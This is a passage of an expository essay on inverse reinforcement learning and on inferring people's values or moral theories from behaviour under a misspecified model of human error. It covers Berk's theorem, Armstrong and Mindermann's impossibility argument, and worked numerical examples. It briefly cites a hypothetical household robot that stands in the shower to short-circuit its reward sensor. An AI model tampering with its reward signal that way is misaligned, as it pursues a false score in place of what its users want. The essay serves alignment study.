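# Learning Morality from Behaviour with a Wrong Model of People: What Inverse Reinforcement Learning Predicts

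## Inferring values from behaviour, and what happens when the model of people is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent values from what it does. It developed in machine learning, but economists have worked on a closely related problem for decades, and biologists have used IRL to study animals. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for how things go, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is called "inverse" because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward.

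An inferred reward can be used to imitate people or to understand what they value. An engineer building a machine that drives like a skilled driver only needs it to drive well, even if the inferred reward matches nothing in the driver's head. Someone who wants to know what the driver cares about needs a reward that captures the driver's real aims. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes these uses and focuses mainly on the second. Learning morality from behaviour also requires a reward that captures people's real aims.

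### Rewards, policies and Bayes' rule

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world that moves in steps. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, and the world passes to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on both. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of IRL, use the example of a car: the states are its possible locations and orientations, the actions are signals to the steering wheel and brake, and the dynamics of the car determine what happens next. A reward function *R(s, a, s′)* attaches a number to each step. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's total score is the discounted sum

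$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. *Q\*(s, a)* is the total the agent can expect from taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

It measures how good an action is with all its consequences counted in.

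Nobody observes *R*. The learner has a record of states and actions, and Bayes' rule turns that record into degrees of belief about *R*, an approach that Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in 2007. The learner starts with a prior, *P(R)*, which says how plausible each reward function was before any data came in, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action:

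$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The result is the posterior. Each action raises the probability of the rewards that made it likely and lowers the probability of the rest. Calculating the posterior requires *P(a | s, R)*, the probability that a person with reward *R* would do *a* in state *s*. The record does not contain this probability, so the learner has to supply it through a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how values produce behaviour.

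### The three usual behavioural models

Most IRL algorithms use one of three. Optimality is the oldest and simplest. The person only ever takes a best action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

A single blunder then rules out every reward function under which it was a blunder. That is too strict for real people, who make mistakes and act on limited information.

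Boltzmann rationality leaves room for mistakes. The person chooses better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in their value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

The parameter β sets how reliably a person chooses the option they value more. When two options differ in value by one unit, a person with β = 1 chooses the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so about 95% of the time.

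Maximum causal entropy keeps the exponential form but changes what the person is trying to do. Entropy, *H*, measures how random a choice is, and the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right].$$

The policy that achieves this is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_\alpha(s,a')/\alpha\right)},$$

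where *Q*<sub>α</sub> obeys the same equation as *Q\** except that a smoothed maximum, α log Σ exp(*Q*<sub>α</sub>/α), stands in for the maximum over next actions. The difference is in how the person looks ahead. A Boltzmann-rational person values each action as if she will act perfectly from the next step on. Under maximum causal entropy she reckons with her own later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a train journey: a route with several changes is slightly faster than the direct train if every connection works out, and slower if one fails. A person who knows she may slip up can sensibly take the direct train.

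Economists arrived at the last of these models from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the person always picks the best option, but her payoffs include momentary shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models yield the same choice probabilities when their scales are matched, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any record of states and actions. But an odd choice is random in the first model, whereas in the economists' model it was the best option for her at that moment.

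### Ambiguity is one problem and error another

Even if the behavioural model is exactly right, the learner may be unable to recover the reward, because several reward functions can produce the same policy. This problem, called partial identifiability, remains even with unlimited data. In the extreme case, when the model assumes that people act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

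Under maximum causal entropy the ambiguity has a tidy form, which Kang derives. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward *r(s, a)* by

$$r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\right].$$

In expectation, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, except for Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. Her behaviour therefore stays the same, though the reward for each step may change a great deal. Magnac and Thesmar, working on the economists' version, proved in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity once the learner knows the discount factor and how the world responds to actions. Economists usually remove it by fixing the reward of one action in every state and measuring the others against it. Skalse and Abate show that for all three standard models the ambiguity does no harm as long as the learned reward is used in the environment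 where it was learned. This is not guaranteed in a new environment.

Misspecification is a different problem, in which the process that produced the data is not among those the learner considers. Skalse and Abate think it is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. One well-documented example is that people discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them impatient about today in a way they would not endorse for next month, while the standard models assume a constant discount rate. The learner can also make errors when a person simply lacks information. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk.

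More data help with neither problem. When two rewards predict the same behaviour, their relative odds stay where the prior set them, so the learner remains undecided and can know it. But when two rewards predict different behaviour and both are wrong, the evidence drives the learner towards one of them, and the classical theory of misspecified Bayesian learning describes which.

### Berk's theorem

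The description uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution *Q* predicts outcomes that really come from *P*:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is the average amount by which *Q*'s log-probability for an observation falls below *P*'s. It is zero when *Q* equals *P* and positive otherwise.

Consider a learner with two hypotheses that make predictions *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub>. By Bayes' rule, each observation *y* multiplies the odds of the first over the second by *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*y*)/*Q*<sub>2</sub>(*y*), so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. If the observations are independent draws from *P*, the law of large numbers makes the average addition settle at *D(P‖Q*<sub>2</sub>*) − D(P‖Q*<sub>1</sub>*)*. After *n* observations the odds have therefore grown roughly as

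$$\exp\left(n\left[D(P\|Q_2) - D(P\|Q_1)\right]\right).$$

The posterior odds grow exponentially in favour of whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth, at a rate that depends only on the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the truth. The odds can therefore grow just as quickly when both divergences are enormous, and they don't measure how bad the favoured hypothesis is.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. He named this set the asymptotic carrier. When the model is correct, the set contains only the true value. If a wrong model has a single closest hypothesis, the learner still becomes certain of it. A wrong model may also have several closest hypotheses, and Berk gave an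 example in which the posterior never converges.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, lists the theorem's conditions: independent observations from one fixed distribution, rather strong restrictions on the likelihoods and the parameter space, and a carrier that lies within the support of the prior, since a learner cannot come to believe a hypothesis she ruled out at the start. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, loosened the restrictions and obtained the result for very large families of hypotheses, provided that the prior puts enough weight near the closest hypothesis and that the family is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed that some such extra condition is needed by constructing a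 case in which the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the closest distribution and the posterior still fails to concentrate there. With a short, finite list of hypotheses, these difficulties mostly disappear, and the argument requires only the law of large numbers.

People most obviously violate the independence condition, because their choices today depend on what they did yesterday. Shalizi extended the theorem to dependent data and found that each hypothesis still loses posterior probability at a rate set by how far its divergence exceeds that of the best available hypothesis. His guarantee is weaker in that it requires the prior to suit the process that generates the data, and he saw no way to guarantee convergence through conditions on the prior alone.

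Berk's theorem does not determine which hypothesis a learner will favour when several fit equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) partly answers that question for a learner with a continuous range of hypotheses and a smooth prior. In Jin's example, a worker with a stalled career may believe that she has no ability, or that she has ability but bad circumstances exactly cancel it. Both explanations fit her record perfectly, but the second depends on more coincidences, so ordinary Bayesian updating moves her towards the first, even if the second is true.

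### Good predictions from the wrong values

Closeness in Berk's sense is closeness of predictions. The learner infers values, which are hidden, from whichever hypothesis predicts best, and those inferred values can be wrong. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), a tutorial for signal-processing engineers, gives a simple example of this kind of error. The data come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the statistician estimates the variance while wrongly assuming that the mean is zero. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to σ² + μ². If the true mean is 3 and the true variance is 1, the statistician becomes certain that the variance is 10. The arithmetic is correct, but because the model fixes the mean at zero, the variance estimate includes the data's displacement from zero.

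A learner who watches people can make the same substitution. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner who concludes that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner who understands the goal could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would lower its accuracy below 99%, and the absurd hypothesis that she enjoys boring tasks would then predict better. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to object that real behaviour is richer than this, and that a person who studies for an exam goes about it differently from one who reads for fun. But they reply that researchers have expected models of the underlying mechanism to predict better than cruder ones before and been disappointed. For example, language models built on grammatical trees did worse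 than models that treated a sentence as a chain of words.

In a small experiment, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. The learner assumes she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that Alice does not care about the work, since a rational person who cared would have done it on the first day. When she does the work on day nine, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. If the record had stopped on day eight, the learner would have kept its false conclusion.

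Misspecification does not always lead the learner to a wrong answer. In a companion case in the engineers' tutorial, the statistician ignores correlations in the data and still converges on the right power. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner who fits a curve on the false assumption of normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. In these cases the false assumption does not bias the estimate of the quantity of interest. Since a behavioural model is nearly always wrong, we need to know whether its particular errors bias the inferred values in one direction. Skalse and Abate proved robustness theorems about how small an error can do so.

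### Moral theories in the place of rewards

The argument so far applies to anything hidden that shapes behaviour, including a moral theory as well as a reward. A moral theory classifies acts as required, permitted or forbidden, but people do not always follow the theory they hold. They may be tired, short of money or avoiding thinking about it. To infer a moral theory from behaviour, a learner therefore needs an account of how people act on the morality they hold, which serves as the behavioural model.

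| In inverse reinforcement learning | In learning a moral theory |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Moral theory |
| Value of an action, *Q\** | Verdict on an act |
| Behavioural model | Account of how people act on their morality, or judge by it |
| Observed states and actions | Observed situations, acts and judgements |

Write *T* for a theory and *B* for such an account. Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(T \mid \text{acts}) \propto P(T) \prod_i P(\text{act}_i \mid \text{situation}_i, T, B).$$

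A moral theory *T* assigns probabilities to acts only when paired with *B*, so the evidence tests the pair (*T*, *B*), and Berk's theorem applies to such pairs. Including the true theory in a long list of candidates is therefore not enough to avoid misspecification. If every theory on the list is paired with the same false *B*, the true pair is missing, and the learner will move towards whichever false pair predicts best, which may contain a false theory.

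The "right theory" could also mean either the moral theory a person holds or the one that is correct. Behaviour is direct evidence of the first. To find the second, a learner must also infer what is correct from what people believe, and a mistake about their beliefs will usually undermine that inference.

### A person who gives three times in ten

Suppose a person believes she is required to help strangers in need when doing so takes little sacrifice. She helps on three of ten such occasions. Two learners use this record to infer whether she thinks helping is required or optional. Both start with even odds.

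The first learner assumes that people mostly live up to their beliefs. Those who think aid required give 90% of the time, and those who think it optional give 10% of the time. Each gift then multiplies the odds for "required" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. Three gifts and seven refusals leave four refusals over, so the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{7-3} = 9^4 = 6{,}561$$

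to 1 in favour of "optional". That is the wrong theory. "Required" was on the learner's list all along, but only in the company of a 90% rate of giving.

The second learner knows that people with this belief give 30% of the time, and that others give 10% of the time. Now a gift multiplies the odds for "required" by 3, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The result is

$$3^3 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^7 \approx 4.6$$

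to 1 in favour of "required", which is right.

If she goes on giving at the same rate, both learners grow surer.

| Occasions | Gifts | First learner's odds for "optional" | Second learner's odds for "required" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6,561 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 43 million to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 100 | 30 | about 10<sup>38</sup> to 1 | 4.7 million to 1 |

The divergences explain these figures. When the true rate is 30%, the divergence is 1.03 for the prediction of 90% and 0.15 for the prediction of 10%, in natural logarithms. The first learner can choose only between those two, and 10% is much closer. The gap of 0.88 multiplies the odds by about 2.4 on each occasion. For the second learner, the pair "required, 30%" has a divergence of zero, so the gap is 0.15 and the odds grow by a factor of only 1.17 each time. The mistaken learner therefore becomes far more confident than the second.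 Confidence grows faster when the hypotheses make more widely separated predictions, and a learner who overestimates how faithfully people follow their beliefs will separate those predictions too widely.

A better prior delays the wrong conclusion only briefly. If the first learner had started at odds of a thousand to one in favour of "required", ten occasions would still have brought the odds to about 6.6 to 1 against it.

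Whether a learner reaches the correct theory depends less on the size of the error in its behavioural model than on whether people's actual rate of giving is above or below a threshold. The first learner's threshold is one half, so it infers that anyone who gives on fewer than half of the occasions thinks aid is optional. If people who think aid is required really gave 70% of the time, the first learner's 90% would still be false and the true pair would still be missing, but seven gifts in ten would favour the correct theory by 6,561 to 1. The second learner's threshold is about 19%. The two learners disagree about the same acts because they started with different figures for how often sincere people do what they think they must.

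The ten occasions do not supply those figures, so the second learner's advantage had to come from something other than watching this person give. If a learner allowed that people who think aid is optional might also give 30% of the time, two pairs would predict exactly the same record, and a thousand more occasions would not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann have turned this difficulty into an impossibility theorem.

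## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle what people value

A learner cannot work out what people value from their behaviour, however much of it it observes, unless it already assumes something about the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove one version of this claim and argue for a stronger one in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

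They give the learner a generous start. It knows how the world responds to every action, and it knows the person's whole policy: what she would do in every situation, including situations she never meets. It can already predict her perfectly, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to split the policy into a reward function *R* and a behavioural model, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and write *p*. A planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π when

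$$p(R) = \pi,$$

and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

Perfect prediction doesn't help with that choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong separates this from attributing preferences to someone in order to satisfy them. A bad attribution made for prediction leads to failed predictions, but one made to help someone may predict everything correctly and still lead the helper to do the wrong thing.

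### Any values fit any behaviour

The basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner turns *R* into π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then *p(R)* = π for every *R*.

Behaviour therefore excludes no reward function. It does exclude some planners. If a person has got up, for example, it excludes a planner that would keep her in bed whatever she values. But every planner that can produce the observed policy remains possible when paired with at least one reward function.

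This is worse than the partial identifiability of the standard models. There the learner knows the planner, and it can reduce much of the ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in many environments that work differently. Here new environments are no use, because a planner that ignores rewards can return whatever the person does in each of them. In terms of probability, the learner needs

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

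and it cannot calculate this without *P(p)*, a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's gap between is and ought.

Economists had found a related difficulty that arises even when people are perfectly rational. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) pointed out that a person's well-being may depend on the options she had as well as the one she took. Someone who shares whenever she can may enjoy giving, or she may share only because she would feel guilty otherwise, and would be happier if the chance never arose. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that asking her to choose in advance whether to have the chance may not settle the matter, because turning it down is itself a choice, and she may feel bad about that too.

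### A third learner watches the giver

The person who gives on three occasions in ten can now meet a third learner. It considers two pairs: "aid is required, and believers comply 30% of the time", and "aid is optional, and people give 30% of the time from habit". Each gift multiplies the odds between them by 0.3/0.3, and each refusal by 0.7/0.7. After ten occasions the odds have changed by a factor of

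$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.3}\right)^3 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.7}\right)^7 = 1.$$

If the learner began at four to one for "required", it stays at four to one, however long it watches.

A longer list of hypotheses lets the odds on the theories move for a while, which can look like learning. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on the two theories. If aid is required, it assigns probability 0.9 to people giving 90% of the time and 0.1 to their giving 30% of the time. If aid is optional, it assigns probability 0.6 to their giving 10% of the time and 0.4 to their giving 30% of the time. After ten occasions with three gifts, the odds are about 5.3 to 1 for "optional". After a hundred occasions with thirty gifts, they are 4 to 1 and stay there, because the behaviour has ruled out every pair that predicts the wrong rate of giving. The remaining ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.1, the probabilities that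 the learner assigned to the 30% rate under each theory before it saw any behaviour.

The same kind of tie can arise with much more restricted models. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results how often each succeeds. If she overlooks half of her successes, and her two options really succeed 80% and 40% of the time, she behaves exactly like someone who notices every success and whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only her actions, and not their results, can never tell which person it is watching, so its odds stay at the prior. Biechy and colleagues proved this for a bias that distorts results at a fixed rate. They leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the person already believes.

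### What a wrong guess can cost

A helper acting on someone's behalf has to pick a policy even if it doesn't know her reward function. Its regret is the difference between the highest total reward it could have achieved for her and the total it did achieve. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that for every policy the helper could follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

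The proof sets each reward function against its mirror image. Call the helper's policy σ and the total it earns *V*. If the true reward is −*R* instead of *R*, every total changes sign. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach under *R*. Then

$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, R) + \text{Reg}(\sigma, -R) = (M - V) + (V - m) = M - m.$$

The two regrets always have the same sum, so at least one of them is half that sum or more. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap between *M* and *m* gives the bound.

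A single decision illustrates the result. The helper can do A or B, one of which is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. If the helper does A with probability *q*, its expected regret is 2(1 − *q*) when A is the better action and 2*q* when B is. Its best strategy is to toss a coin, which guarantees an expected regret of no more than 1.

Everitt and colleagues considered robots whose reward signal may be faulty. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could treat that reading as false and bake cakes instead. But if any reading could be false in any way, the false one might be the reading for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann replaced the faulty sensor with an unknown planner. A reviewer of an earlier draft, submitted to the machine-learning conference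 NeurIPS (2018), thought that this step had not taken much work and that the paper's real contribution was its argument about simplicity.

The bound covers only the worst case. A learner whose prior strongly favours some reward functions over others can do much better on average, so the obvious response is to give it a sensible prior.

### Four rivals to the true account

Occam's razor is the usual candidate for such a prior. Its most general formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so a hypothesis 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. Simplicity priors get around most theorems of this type, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they fail here because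 some absurd pairs are very simple.

One of them combines an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

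The greedy planner then chooses exactly the actions she takes. An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, makes the same choices if its reward function is −*R*<sub>π</sub>.

The remaining alternative reverses the true account. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then proceeds as *p* would. If (*p*, *R*) is the true pair, then (−*p*, −*R*) is also compatible with the behaviour, since the two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens could beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Two aims that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her call. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him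 win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them.

Each pair has a counterpart in morals.

| Planner and reward | Moral counterpart |
|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | People have no morality, only habits |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever was done | Whatever people do is right by their lights |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever was done | People reliably do what they believe wrong |
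| True planner and true reward, both reversed | People hold the opposite of their real morality and fail at it in the opposite way |

The last of these makes good sense of the woman who gives three times in ten, though it sounds the strangest in general terms. Suppose she believes aid is required and falls short seven times. On the reversed account, she believes giving to strangers is wrong, perhaps because it makes them dependent, and she lives up to this belief seven times but gives in to soft-heartedness the other three. Both descriptions fit her record exactly, but someone who wanted to help her act on her own principles would give her opposite advice depending on which one they accepted.

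### Why Occam's razor does not remove them

The argument about complexity compares the lengths of programs. Take any compatible pair, including the true one. Running its planner on its reward yields π, and this takes one short instruction. Once a program has π, a few more lines turn it into any of the first three pairs in the table. For example, the greedy planner needs only a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions. If the additions never cost more than *c* bits, then

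$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*), where *p*<sub>π</sub> is the indifferent planner. The same inequality holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. No compatible pair, however elegant, can be more than *c* bits shorter than any of these three. The reversed pair needs only two minus signs, so its length differs from that of the true pair by at most *c* bits in either direction.

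As with the third learner, more evidence cannot help, because every pair in the table reproduces the entire policy.

Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward allows a reward of zero, and requiring a simple planner allows the greedy one. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that one could divide all situations into two groups and treat the person as acting out of habit in one and greedily in the other, which can split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

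### How much of the argument is proof

The inequality shows that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible length, but not that they are shorter than the true pair. If the true pair is the shortest and *c* is 20 bits, a learner could favour it over the indifferent planner by up to a million to one. To show that Occam's razor leads to the absurd pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair, or any pair that people would find reasonable, to be considerably longer than the minimum. They state this as a conjecture and support it informally.

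Armstrong and Mindermann base this view partly on how detailed human errors are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people has to include the size of the error in each case. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to extract values from behaviour.

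This evidence makes it likely that any reasonable pair is long. But the conjecture concerns the difference in length between the pair and the policy, and the policy is long too, since it covers everything a person would do in every situation. If behaviour comes from values and a flawed process for pursuing them, the shortest program that generates the behaviour may well contain both. The indifferent planner would then have to include that program plus an extra line, making it slightly longer than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a reasonable pair also records which of a person's choices were mistakes, and that the policy alone does not contain this information. That is a good reason to expect the pair to be longer than the policy only if no short program can derive the mistakes from the policy. Nobody has found such a program or shown that none exists.

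Physicists still use Occam's razor, even though one could build the same sort of degenerate theory in physics, for instance by listing the whole history of the universe as its "initial conditions" and adding a law that nothing further happens. Armstrong makes a similar comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, where he imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever count against this theory, but that hardly matters, because it makes the same predictions as general relativity. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that tried to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it adopted. This explains why a tie is more dangerous with preferences than with physics, but it doesn't show that simplicity is more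 likely to pick the wrong account.

The result about reversed pairs is better supported because it does not need the conjecture. Still, two pairs of "similar complexity" can differ enough to matter. If two minus signs add ten bits, a learner starts by favouring the pair without them by about a thousand to one. But which pair has the minus signs depends on whether the programming language treats pursuing an aim or thwarting it as the basic operation. A designer who chooses a language in which pursuit is basic has put an assumption about people in the language instead of the prior.

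The choice of language also affects the rest of the argument. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could even design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, meaning one in which *c* is intuitively small, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The NeurIPS reviewer complained that the earlier draft did not bound its constant or justify its main assumption about complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply on that assumption persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

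### Whether anyone starts from so little

Every working method assumes something beyond simplicity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning and find that both fields assume people make choices that maximise an expected reward. This is a strong assumption, but it can work very well. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most drivers are trying to get where they are going, so a model that treats their routes as sensible is roughly correct.

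An observer who assumes less about an agent can infer less about its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines an agent that is still learning how to act well, and assumes only that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. In general, an observer can then infer only which action the agent prefers in each state. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can bound the error in the inferred reward function, with a bound that depends on how often the agent visited each state.

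Another option is to learn the planner from people whose rewards are already known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, take Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to mean that every method must either assume a behavioural model or learn one from such cases. Their method trains on examples of behaviour labelled with the correct reward. It did almost as well as possible on an earlier test with suboptimal agents, and it does not need to know what kind of mistakes people make, as long as the kind is the same in training and in use. In a robotics experiment, the researcher knows the reward because she sets the task. But nobody can supply a sample of people labelled with the moral theories they really hold, because someone would first have to decide which of each person's acts expressed their morality and which were lapses.

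So the theorem implies that when actual learners reach a sensible conclusion about what people value, part of it came from their assumptions. It does not predict that they will conclude that people have no values.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are premises about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These premises distinguish between pairs of planner and reward that no observation could tell apart. One example, from Armstrong's later post *Normative assumptions*, is that people are right when they say they regret something. He and Mindermann hope that a small set of such premises will be enough and that data can supply the rest.

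Kőszegi and Rabin give an example in which one modest assumption makes it possible to infer both a person's beliefs and her preferences from her choices. A woman bets on coin flips. After three heads she bets on tails, even when the other bet offers higher stakes, and after three tails she bets on heads. If we assume that she values money equally however the coin lands, her bets show that she commits the gambler's fallacy of thinking that tails is due after a run of heads. She is then offered gambles that pay in fruit. After three heads, she prefers a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges, so she must like oranges more. A learner that took her to be rational could still explain her choices by giving her a peculiar taste for betting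 on tails after heads. The assumption about money, which did not come from her bets, rules out that explanation.

A premise about guilt could break the tie over the woman who gives three times in ten. Suppose that people who think aid required express guilt after half of their refusals, and that people who think it optional do so after a tenth. If she expresses guilt after four of her seven refusals, the odds move to

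$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^4 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^3 \approx 107$$

to 1 in favour of "required". But expressing guilt is behaviour too, and her full policy already includes it. If the learner allowed that people who think aid optional might express guilt half the time out of politeness, the tie would return. The new observations help only because the learner has assumed what guilt means.

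A plausible premise can also lead to a bad conclusion. Many of us would say that a man who cannot wake up without coffee might really prefer to drink less. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that similar reasoning could lead a machine to conclude that people want heroin. Anyone who tried heroin would act as if she wanted more, so the machine might decide that her mistake was not having tried it.

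Looking inside a person can sometimes settle what they value. If we could read Alice's thoughts at the poker table as a program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's manner and call when it is below one half. Either finding would tell us whether she wants the money, provided that the parts of the program do what their names suggest. In other cases, several reward functions fit an agent even when we know everything about how it works. Armstrong's *Humans have no values* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button until the switch is pressed again. The switch may change what the agent wants, or it may stop the agent from doing what it wants.

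People nevertheless judge one another's motives and mistakes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement needs explaining, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If behaviour fits every set of values, observers who agree must share some premises that they did not learn from observation. The inference is sound, but a shared premise could be false, and the studies of Americans and Indians suggest that people share only some premises. Nearly everyone would agree that a drunk man who knocks over a dresser did not mean to. People agree much less about whether a rich man who never gives to charity is failing to do what he thinks he must, or sincerely thinks he need not give.

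## The view that small errors about people can yield badly wrong values

No learner's model of human behaviour will be exactly right, but one hopes that a nearly right model leads to nearly right values. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the model a learner can tolerate. Their results were mixed, and a second paper a year later had more discouraging results.

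### A wrong model that fits perfectly

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies, like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. A person with the true reward function *R\** acts according to the true model *g*, so the learner sees the policy *g(R\*)*. The learner assumes a different model, *f*. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function *R*<sub>h</sub> that would have produced the same policy if *f* were true:

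$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

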